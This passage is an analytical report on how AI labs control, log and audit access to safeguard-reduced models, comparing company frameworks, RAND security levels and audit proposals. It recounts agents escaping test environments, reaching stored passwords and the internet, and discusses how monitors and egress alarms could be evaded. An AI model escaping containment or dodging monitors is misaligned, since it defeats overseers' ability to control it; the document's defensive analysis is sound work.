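Meta's February 2025 framework is less detailed, but it usefully limits who can access dangerous models. If a model reaches "high" risk in cyber, chemical or biological threats, Meta won't release it and will restrict access to a core research team. At "critical" risk, Meta will stop development, restrict access to a small number of experts, and protect the model against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The access limits apply to the model and not just its weight files,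 so they should cover people who only send prompts. But these measures take effect only after Meta decides that a model is that dangerous, and the commercial qualification allows weaker protection against theft. Meta doesn't mention reduced-refusal versions separately.

In its August 2025 framework, xAI claimed that its security was already good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, but it gave little detail with which to check this. That same month, it sued Xuechen Li for allegedly copying confidential files to his own storage. The allegations don't establish that he could have taken any weights. Still, an employee can also be a non-state attacker, and the framework has no special protection for models without safeguards.

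Microsoft's February 2025 framework is more specific. For high-risk models, Microsoft promises to encrypt the weights, defend against criminal groups and insiders, and restrict access to the most capable models' weights mainly to core research, safety and security teams. For future models that pose a critical risk, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights, but it acknowledges that these practices need more work.

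Microsoft doesn't mention helpful-only models either. Its access list includes the safety and security teams, who are most likely to need them, so the restriction would exclude most of the company but not the main users. Microsoft's security also matters to other developers because its cloud service runs Claude as well as its own models. A weakness in its data centres could expose Claude's weights, which Anthropic protects carefully everywhere else.

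## What labs say about who may use these models and how use is logged

The approvals that labs require for weight access don't cover a tester who only sends prompts to a helpful-only model. To control that, a lab needs separate rules on who may send prompts and a record of what they send. OpenAI has published many rules on internal use since its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of them are meant to catch a misbehaving model and would catch a dishonest employee only some of the time.

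### What a full system would decide and record

Delaney and colleagues want labs to tell regulators how many people have access at each level, how they vet those people, what they log, and what security violations they have found. Their definition of internal use includes staff running a released model with reduced safety filters.

Totals like these would let a regulator compare companies. To control an individual tester, a lab also has to make several decisions before the tester's first prompt and record each one.

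| Decision | What the lab records | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| User | One named person, their employer and the vetting they passed | A shared login hides who sent a prompt |
| Model | The exact version, and which safeguards are off | An approver takes a helpful-only model for the ordinary one |
| Project | The purpose and, for a cyber test, the permitted targets | Someone passes off a real attack as a test |
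| Time | An expiry date | A contractor's login works after the contract ends |
| Tools | Whether the model can run code, browse or reach other systems | A tester who only needs written answers gets an agent that can act |
| Log | Prompts, answers and actions, stored where neither the user nor the model can edit them | The user or the model removes the evidence |
| Reader | Who reviews the log, and how soon | Nobody looks until the harm is done |
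| Stop | Who can halt a run, and who can restart it | Staff see an alert and let the run continue |

Suppose a lab hires a biologist for two weeks to judge how much a helpful-only model could help someone make a weapon. Her login would open only that model, in a plain text window without web access, and would expire after the two weeks. Someone outside her project team would review the log. Nearly all her questions would look dangerous, because the lab hired her to ask them, so a filter for dangerous questions couldn't separate honest work from misuse. The reviewer would have to compare her prompts with her project. A request for ransomware would stand out, but a request for more detail about a weapon than the test plan needs would be much harder to spot, and perhaps only another biologist would notice it.

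Reading a random sample of prompts would miss most short episodes of misuse. If reviewers read 1% of all prompts and an employee sends five bad ones, they have about a 5% chance of seeing any of the five. Reading 10% raises the chance to 41%. A lab would do better to have software compare every prompt with the user's approved project and pass the mismatches to a person.

Storing the text costs very little, because fifty testers who each read ten pages of answers a day would produce about 550 MB a year. But the log is also a collection of attacks, so the lab has to protect it as one and limit who can read it.

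### Disclosures by Anthropic, Google and Meta

Delaney and colleagues summarise several uses of helpful-only versions of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card. Snapshots without safeguards existed alongside the standard model during training. In a trial on virology protocols, Anthropic compared people who used a helpful-only snapshot with people who used Claude Opus 4.6 and people who had no AI help. It also used helpful-only versions to test how well the model could evade safeguards and run influence operations.

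Outsiders can learn from these disclosures what the access was for. A regulator would also want to know how many people had it, when it ended and who read their prompts. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry would limit the harm insiders can do with less restricted internal tools, but Anthropic hasn't committed to following them if other labs don't.

Google DeepMind's framework, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, gives examples of protections for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which the model might undermine human control. These protections address the risk from the model rather than from the person using it. Meta's limit on who may work with a high-risk model is closer to a rule on users, but its framework doesn't describe how Meta would record what those people do.

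Delaney and colleagues write that some of their recommendations, particularly on insiders, go beyond current industry practice. They recommend that labs describe their controls to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public account could show a malicious insider how to get around them. A lab may therefore log every prompt and have good reasons not to describe publicly how it does so. The lack of public detail is weak evidence that controls are missing, but it means outsiders can't check them.

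### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company is placing new limits on its research computers, restricting outgoing connections to a small set of approved destinations and closing indirect routes through shared services, like the one its agents had used. High-risk jobs are allowed no internet access, direct or indirect, and at most can use a service that supplies stored copies of online material. Other research jobs may fetch live pages through the same service, but only case by case. Separate firewalls enforce the limits so that a job can't simply change its own limits by taking over one system.

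High-risk code written by a model must run in a virtual machine that restricts access to the host computer. One network barrier surrounds the virtual machine and a second surrounds the whole cluster. For work on Astra, OpenAI also restricted which tools the model could use, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers every use with tools. The monitors examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage, data theft and attempts to bypass security. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, in order: probes that read the model's internal activity,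 a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. A human response follows.

Under the rule for severe alerts, the system should notify the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting the activity (Fortune, 2026). If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the run. A dangerous run could therefore continue for an hour after detection even if everyone follows the rule. That is still a large improvement on what happened on 19 July, when a pause half an hour after the first alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored passwords.

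OpenAI's wording leaves some room for judgement. The alert time is a goal, and responders are "expected to" pause the activity. In August the company was still building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responded to the alert.

### Control Room and the November account

By November, staff could stop a job faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job to stop. When that job next requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permission checks. If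 Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from frontier research jobs until the service is back.

That design removes an obvious route for an insider, which is to disable the system before starting a forbidden run. It also gives OpenAI much of what it needs for a register of use, since every research job already has an ID. OpenAI would have to tie each ID to a named person, an approved project and an expiry date. Control Room could then refuse jobs whose approval had expired.

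OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's development and use into three stages, which are research, use by employees and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and monitors everything its frontier research models do. If one reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees may then use it with access to the internet and company systems.

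Under the new arrangements, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause is better evidence than the written rules because it shows that an alert can now interrupt expensive work, which the ExploitGym alert in June did not do.

The barriers are imperfect, and OpenAI doesn't claim that nothing can get out. It has teams of its own models attack them, and the findings listed in *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. On the day of the November account, California's attorney general said the state had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments. The state wants a court order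 requiring safeguards, which could turn some of these voluntary rules into legal duties.

### How far the rules would catch an employee

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, calls for safeguards that can withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)" as well as misaligned models. But the monitors introduced after July check whether a model departs from its instructions. They are not looking for an employee who misuses a model without refusals to write an exploit, because that model is following its instructions.

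The new rules would still stop some misuse. If an employee told an agent in the research environment to attack another company, the network limits would apply, and the monitors might flag the attack regardless of who ordered it. OpenAI is also adding sensors that detect users or programs gaining extra permissions, and decoys that set off an alarm. These could catch an employee who tries to reach a model outside their own project.

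A request for dangerous text is harder to catch because it doesn't require tools, and the August rule on reasoning monitors applies only when the model is using them. This gap had narrowed by November, when OpenAI was monitoring most internal use and all activity by its frontier research models, but the unmonitored use could still include conversations with older or smaller models. An attack generator trained only to write jailbreaks might be less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, the August rule wouldn't cover it even when it used tools.

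The safety review before employees get a model doesn't solve the problem of insider misuse. It checks that the model behaves as intended, but a helpful-only model is intended to answer harmful requests, so one that passes could be just what a dishonest employee wants. Ordinary research models may raise the same concern, because OpenAI notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Many researchers may therefore be able to query models that have weak refusals but aren't labelled helpful-only.

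Misuse is easiest to hide in a cyber test. If OpenAI ran its production classifiers during one without letting them block anything, they would flag so much legitimate work that a real attack could go unnoticed. Running them this way would be much more useful in other tests. For example, an employee assigned to test a model's chemistry has no obvious reason to trigger the cyber classifier.

OpenAI sends alerts to research staff as well as security and safety staff, since researchers are often best able to explain what a model is doing. But the person misusing the model could be one of those researchers, or a friend of one. A lab could let researchers explain an alert but require someone outside the project to close it.

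OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations, under the oversight of a board committee. This arrangement provides some check on executives' policy decisions, but the committee would need to see the access records itself to catch an executive using an unrestricted model for private ends.

In one respect, people are easier to monitor than models, because an employee's request is in the prompt. The employee can lie about the purpose or split the request into harmless-looking pieces, but can't get a useful answer without giving the model some idea of what they want. Fortune notes research suggesting that a model's written reasoning, by contrast, doesn't always reflect its real goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

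### Vetted customers and contractors

Anthropic's 2025 arrangement for exempting customers from certain classifier blocks covers several of the decisions in the table. Anthropic exempts only customers it already has a relationship with, and checks that each organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has kept to its usage policy. It continues to monitor exempted customers, and can switch the classifiers back on if it finds misuse or use beyond the agreed purpose. Anthropic could apply the same conditions to its own staff and add an expiry date, which its 2025 description doesn't mention.

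Anthropic monitors an exempted customer's use after the event instead of blocking it in advance, so it can cut the customer off after a harmful answer but can't take the answer back. The exemption applies to an organisation, which may have hundreds of employees, and Anthropic doesn't learn much about each of them from its checks on the company. The customer would have to keep its own list of users and share it with Anthropic when something went wrong.

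Contractor accounts have the same weakness. Outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's login. A lab may know which vendor an account belongs to but not who is using it. Giving each person their own login with a physical security key would make sharing accounts much harder.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Outside evaluators need different kinds of access for different tests, and each kind exposes something different. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to match the two. Their paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all, some from the labs. Google funded the project.

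The matrix rates the severity of seven risks for each of six types of access, which range from sending prompts to working with a model's internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. The table below applies those risks to a helpful-only model that a lab lends to an outside tester.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Model theft | A thief copies the weights from the tester's machines |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone trains another model on the answers |
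| Model manipulation | A tester who can retrain the model adds a hidden behaviour |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | A jailbreak the tester discovers also works on the public product |
| Accidental exposure | The tester leaves results in a public folder |
| Credential compromise | An attacker steals the tester's login |
| Access persistence | The login still works after the test |

Hurel and colleagues then suggest technical, procedural and contractual measures for each risk, and assign each one to the developer, the evaluator or both. The measures follow the familiar security principles of giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and assuming that an attacker will get in somewhere. A lab using the matrix would start with the planned test, choose the least access that allows it, look up the main risks and agree with the evaluator on who handles each.

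This division of responsibility is the most useful part for safeguard-reduced models, because a lab and a contractor can each assume that the other is monitoring. The ratings are less certain because they are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and expect the matrix to change as new threats appear.

The matrix also needs an extra dimension for helpful-only models. Hurel and colleagues organise risk by depth of access and attacker skill. Permission to send prompts is the shallowest access to an ordinary model, because the refusals and classifiers are still in place, but on a helpful-only model it gives the tester everything a successful jailbreak would, and usually better answers. A lab should therefore rate each combination of access and missing safeguards separately. The seven risks also leave out a model escaping the evaluator's own test environment, which happened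 in tests by Irregular, one of the evaluators the paper names.

The paper does not cover government testers, although they do a lot of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its American counterpart has voluntary testing agreements with leading developers. A government may have better vetting than a start-up, but it may be unwilling to let a company read prompts that contain secret information about weapons. In that case the government has to keep and review the log itself. The institute had no live agent monitoring during its incident in July, which suggests that a lab should ask how the government will do this before giving it access.

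### Slower research, staff privacy and fewer outside tests

OpenAI says its new controls have come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", and safety researchers use the same systems as everyone else. Monitoring every token a model produces adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI made this monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. A team that has to wait for approval or share a smaller pool of chips will finish fewer tests before a release, and may therefore miss a danger.

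Much of that burden comes from containing and monitoring models, though, and checking who uses them should add far less. A lab can approve a project once and let its members send thousands of prompts without further approval. Automated red-teaming can run under one standing approval if its output stays in a protected network. Many safety tests don't need a helpful-only model, so even a slow approval process for using one would delay only a small part of the lab's research.

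OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The lab could record access approvals there by listing everyone with query access to the resulting models, and update the list each time it produces the documentation.

Logging every prompt also intrudes on employees' privacy. They use AI assistants for drafts, complaints about colleagues and sometimes personal questions, and a manager with access to the logs could search them for people who plan to leave or report the company to a regulator. European law limits how employers can monitor staff. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. The Romanian courts had not checked whether the company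 had told him beforehand how extensive the monitoring would be.

A lab can avoid most of this conflict by keeping safeguard-reduced models apart from the assistant that staff use every day. It can then log all use of the safeguard-reduced models, tell users about the logging each time they sign in, and forbid personal use, while monitoring the everyday assistant more lightly. Reviewers of the sensitive log should leave a record of what they open, and managers shouldn't be able to search the log alone. Anthropic already monitors customers' conversations under privacy and data-retention limits, so a lab can monitor use without reading everything or keeping it forever.

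Strict rules may hurt outside testing the most. Hurel and colleagues describe a situation in which developers restrict access over security concerns, while evaluators don't get the information they need for useful tests. Labs would then increasingly be checking their own work. Hurel and colleagues propose a common set of access levels and security requirements, so that evaluators don't have to negotiate from scratch with every lab. Small groups might still struggle to meet the requirements, and because Google funded the project, any rule that would make testing harder deserves close scrutiny. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, since a lab that can read all their prompts could train its next model on them. An independent body could hold the log instead and open it only after an alert.

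Labs can also have outside testers work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study AI models. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. On-site work reduces the chance that a login or a folder of attacks leaks from an evaluator's own systems, but it suits only a few organisations, and OpenAI controls the premises. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring). These are again failings of models, but assessors who are already on site could also inspect the list of people with access to helpful-only models and a sample of the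 logs, neither of which a lab can safely publish.

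## How disclosed practice compares with the proposed standards

Most outside assessors have graded AI companies on their public promises, because the companies have let very few assessors see how they protect their models. A low score can mean that a company has weak security or only that it described its security badly. In January 2026, a group of researchers proposed audits in which outsiders would read the confidential details and publish their conclusions.

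### What the outside scores measure

The most detailed scoring comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded 12 companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed every score. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

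Scores varied widely for containment measures, the security controls that protect a model against theft or escape. Amazon scored 74%, after describing its security over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and Meta 10%. The South Korean company Naver scored 0%, as did xAI, which wrote only that it had put "appropriate" security standards in place.

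Stelling and colleagues gave a separate grade for how clearly each company defines what its security has to achieve. OpenAI listed security measures but scored 10% because it doesn't state how much security is enough. Google DeepMind scored 75%, as did Meta, although Meta listed hardly any measures. The Emirati company G42 scored highest, at 90%, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write its framework. No company scored above 50% for evidence that its controls meet their target. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outside checks, and each scored 25% for it.

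The study covers only frameworks, so Anthropic got no credit for its separate 2025 report on ASL-3 controls. Anthropic has also replaced the policy that SaferAI graded, and OpenAI has changed its security a great deal since July 2026.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of published research written with help from more than 100 experts, reached a similar view. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that security varies across the industry and "may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers". Some developers have committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Labs could make some improvements quickly, but securing buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years.

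Newer scorecards measure other things. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that seven independent experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic again got the highest grade, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Each overall grade combines six areas of safety, so a high grade doesn't establish that a company's weights are secure.

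In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI tested products directly for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. In July they found 63 in xAI's Grok 4.5 for requests about weapons of mass destruction and explosives, and 18 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for requests about hacking. They found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

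Those results matter for internal models too, because an insider gains more from a helpful-only model when the public version is hard to jailbreak. The companies with the best public safeguards therefore have the most to lose from misuse of their internal models. A dishonest xAI employee might get what they wanted from the public Grok 4.5, while one at Anthropic would have much more reason to seek out a version of Fable 5 without safeguards.

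### Estimates of the labs' security levels

None of these scores places a lab on RAND's scale. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was her own impression, since the labs don't publish their levels.

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026: *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's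 internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

Anthropic's objection is fair, because assessors working from outside could have missed controls as well as weaknesses. But the company's own statements also indicate that it doesn't fully meet the aim of SL3. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and in August Anthropic still put sophisticated insiders out of scope. The estimate for OpenAI depends more on the unnamed sources.

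If Thiergart and the newspaper's sources are both right, these two labs have moved up by less than one level in 18 months.

A single security level for a whole company can also hide differences between its models. The rating in EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) applies to the labs, not to particular models. A lab could protect its main product at SL3 while keeping a helpful-only snapshot on a research cluster with weaker security. OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint in July shows how that might happen.

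### The controls compared

The table compares RAND's requirements with what three companies have disclosed. The sources for Anthropic are its policies, ASL-3 report and risk reports. The sources for OpenAI are its Preparedness Framework and its posts about security and the July incident, and the main source for Google DeepMind is its Frontier Safety Framework. "Nothing public found" means no description of the control was found in those documents, though the company may still use it. "Not done" marks a gap the company has acknowledged.

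| Control | SL3 | SL4 (adds to SL3) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people with weight access | At most 100 through a secure environment, 50 on an isolated network, 20 able to copy | No looser than SL3 | Access by job role; nothing public found on numbers | Access by job need; nothing public found on numbers | Nothing public found |
| Two-party control | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy | Even two people together need further approval to reach the machines | A second person approves each request, and access expires | More than one person approves access to stored weights | Nothing public found |
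| Egress limits | For example, under 1% of the weights' size a year from an environment that runs any code | For example, hardware caps all outgoing data at 5% a year | In use; nothing public found on their size | Lists of approved destinations; nothing public found on volume | Nothing public found |
| Device control | Weights only on dedicated machines | Weights in a separate installation | Approved software only, with monitoring of devices | Nothing public found on staff devices | Hardened developer computers in the 2024 framework; RAND's levels since |
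| Insider-threat programme | Background checks, screening every six months, alerts for unusual activity | Reliability programme like the one for nuclear-weapons staff | Decoys and alerts; adequate defence against sophisticated insiders not done | Decoys and sensors on the way; nothing public found on screening | Recommends SL2, which omits insiders, for models that can help with weapons; has signed the EU Code, which covers them |
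| Logging of prompts to safeguard-reduced models | Staff read samples of sensitive interactions; no separate rule for these models | No separate rule | Nothing public found on use by staff | Monitors most internal use; no separate rule found | Nothing public found |
| Partner environments | Approval for each copy, such as one for a new data centre; no cap on outsiders who only send prompts | No cap on such outsiders | Policy covers partners' premises; nothing public found on testers' own systems | Plans to recommend controls to outside testers | Nothing public found |
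| Adversarial testing | An outside team with staff logins simulates a malicious insider | No weaker than SL3 | Hires specialists to attack its systems; results unpublished | Its own models attack its research barriers; some results published | Tests its security measures; results unpublished |
| Outside audit | Outside testing, but no certificate | No certificate | Auditors reviewed the early design of ASL-3; findings unpublished | Framework includes independent audits for "High" models; nothing public found on results | Nothing public found |

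Anthropic's column is the fullest, but it lacks the figures needed to judge whether the company meets SL3. A thief could take a whole model in 100 days under an egress limit of 1% of its size per day, but would need 100 years under a limit of 1% per year. Anthropic could truthfully report having egress limits in either case. Likewise, two-party control protects less well if hundreds of people can approve each other's requests than if ten can.

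OpenAI has disclosed more about its monitoring than about its other safeguards. Before the July incident, it had reported using a reasoning model to check about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). It has published much less about how it screens staff or how many of them can access the model weights.

Google's column has the most gaps, partly because its framework cites RAND levels instead of listing controls. Google has published a good deal about its general security, including BeyondCorp, its long-standing system for checking employees' devices before they connect to company services. Those descriptions aren't specific to model weights, so they don't show whether a researcher could copy a version of Gemini that doesn't refuse requests.

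An empty cell is weak evidence that a control is missing, and a filled cell is only somewhat better evidence that the control works. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores may underrate companies that do more than they write down and overrate companies that break their promises. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

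### Theft and misuse in place

Both the standards and the disclosures deal mainly with theft. Only the row on logging prompts mainly covers employees who misuse a model without copying it, and RAND has no separate logging requirement for safeguard-reduced models. Some other controls, such as background checks, could help prevent this misuse, but RAND designed them around access to the weights.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* assumes a baseline of security measures with the same emphasis, drawing on companies' documents and other literature. The baseline consists of egress limits, multi-party access to the most sensitive assets, lists of approved software, hardware security keys, divided networks and central detection of unusual activity. Only central detection would have much chance of catching an authorised employee who asked a helpful-only model for an exploit.

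Laws and company policies are also uneven. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged that company policies, the California and New York laws and the EU Code all fully cover information security, but that only the EU Code fully covers deliberate misuse, while the others cover it partially. Their misuse category includes customers as well as employees, so coverage of misuse by employees could be even less complete.

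The gap exists partly because companies use security controls to prevent theft of the weights, and refusals, filters and usage monitoring to prevent misuse of the public product. Anthropic's ASL-3 target for misuse, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, concerns what attackers can get from "any generally accessible systems". A helpful-only model for internal tests isn't generally accessible, so the misuse target doesn't cover its use, although the security standard still covers its weights.

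OpenAI's framework comes closer to covering internal use. One of its three aims for safeguards against misuse is "Trust-based Access", or limiting access to vetted users, which OpenAI could apply to its own staff as well as to customers. OpenAI's monitoring is the main exception to the focus on theft, although the company built it mainly to catch misbehaving models.

RAND and the three companies all set stricter security requirements for more capable models, but none sets a higher security level for a model because it refuses less. RAND's measure against connections that bypass monitoring and Anthropic's non-binding recommendation on less restricted internal tools come closest to being exceptions.

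This omission matters little for theft, because a competent thief can remove an ordinary model's refusals anyway. It matters more for query access, because a rule based on capability treats a guarded product and its equally capable helpful-only version alike, even though only the helpful-only version will readily write an exploit for whoever asks. A stricter rule would therefore do the most good if it covered who may send prompts and what happens to the answers.

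### Secrecy and confidential audits

Labs argue that publishing details of their security would help attackers. The strength of this argument depends on the detail. If thieves know that an alarm goes off when 1 GB leaves in an hour, they can send 0.9 GB an hour. A list of exceptions to two-party control would help them even more, because it would show them where to start.

Other details would help an attacker much less. The number of people with access doesn't identify any of them, and a capable spy agency could probably estimate it. Knowing that a lab logs every prompt doesn't help employees avoid the log, and may deter some from misusing the model. Security engineers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the keys. Labs therefore have good reason to withhold alarm thresholds and known weaknesses, but much less reason to withhold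 roughly how many people have access or whether they keep logs.

Even a much more open lab would have to keep some things secret, and outsiders would need expert help to interpret the rest. Brundage and colleagues conclude that publication alone can't justify trust in a lab. They propose independent auditors with access to confidential information, as in financial auditing. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and possibly regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or edited version.

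The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can give. They measure the depth of the audit, so a lab with poor security could still receive a very thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What auditors can examine | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
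| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with classifiers on or off, and some internal documents | Possible already |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Samples of logs, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews with staff | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Possibly early 2027 |
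| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Records that reveal tampering, hardware, and premises without notice | Possibly late 2027 |

The AAL proposal recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the best-known product and miss a riskier internal model. At AAL-1, auditors might never learn that a helpful-only version exists. At AAL-2, they could check access records and interview the people who use it, but they would rely on the company not to hide any models. At AAL-3, they would look for undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, but they might miss a run that trained the refusals out of an existing model, because that takes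 little computing power. Only AAL-4 is meant to reveal small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards.

AAL-2 is probably enough for ordinary insider misuse, because the company also wants to catch the culprit and has no reason to hide the model from auditors. The higher levels matter more if the suspect is an executive who can decide what the auditors see.

Some evidence already suggests that this kind of access is worth having. In October 2026, outside researchers with deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps in it. Cost isn't a strong objection to such access. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so for a company that builds one a year, an audit costing a few million dollars a year would add perhaps 1% to development costs.

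A better objection is that auditors add to the number of people who know a lab's weaknesses. Security experts also make mistakes, as the incidents at Irregular showed, and auditors may go easy on a client that chose and pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and jobs at AI companies. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

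Some supporters of audits would profit from them. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research which security work mattered most, and protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether the conflict of interest had influenced the recommendations. The conflict is a reason to choose auditors carefully, but a weak argument against audits, since the labs have an even larger interest in how their own security is judged.

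Audits also go out of date. A lab can create a new model variant or switch off a filter the day after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

There is also no suitable standard for auditing safeguard-reduced models. RAND's levels don't limit who may send prompts, so auditors would have to add their own checks. They could ask for a list of every model version that refuses less than the public product, then check whether the people with access to each version work on current projects.

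Auditors could also test the monitoring. With permission from a few executives, an employee would ask a helpful-only model for something outside their project, and the auditors would time how long it took anyone to notice. RAND already recommends a simulated insider attack at SL3, and this test would extend the idea from stealing weights to misusing a model in place. If the lab failed, the auditors could withhold the result until it had fixed the problem, so that dishonest employees wouldn't learn that misuse could go unnoticed.
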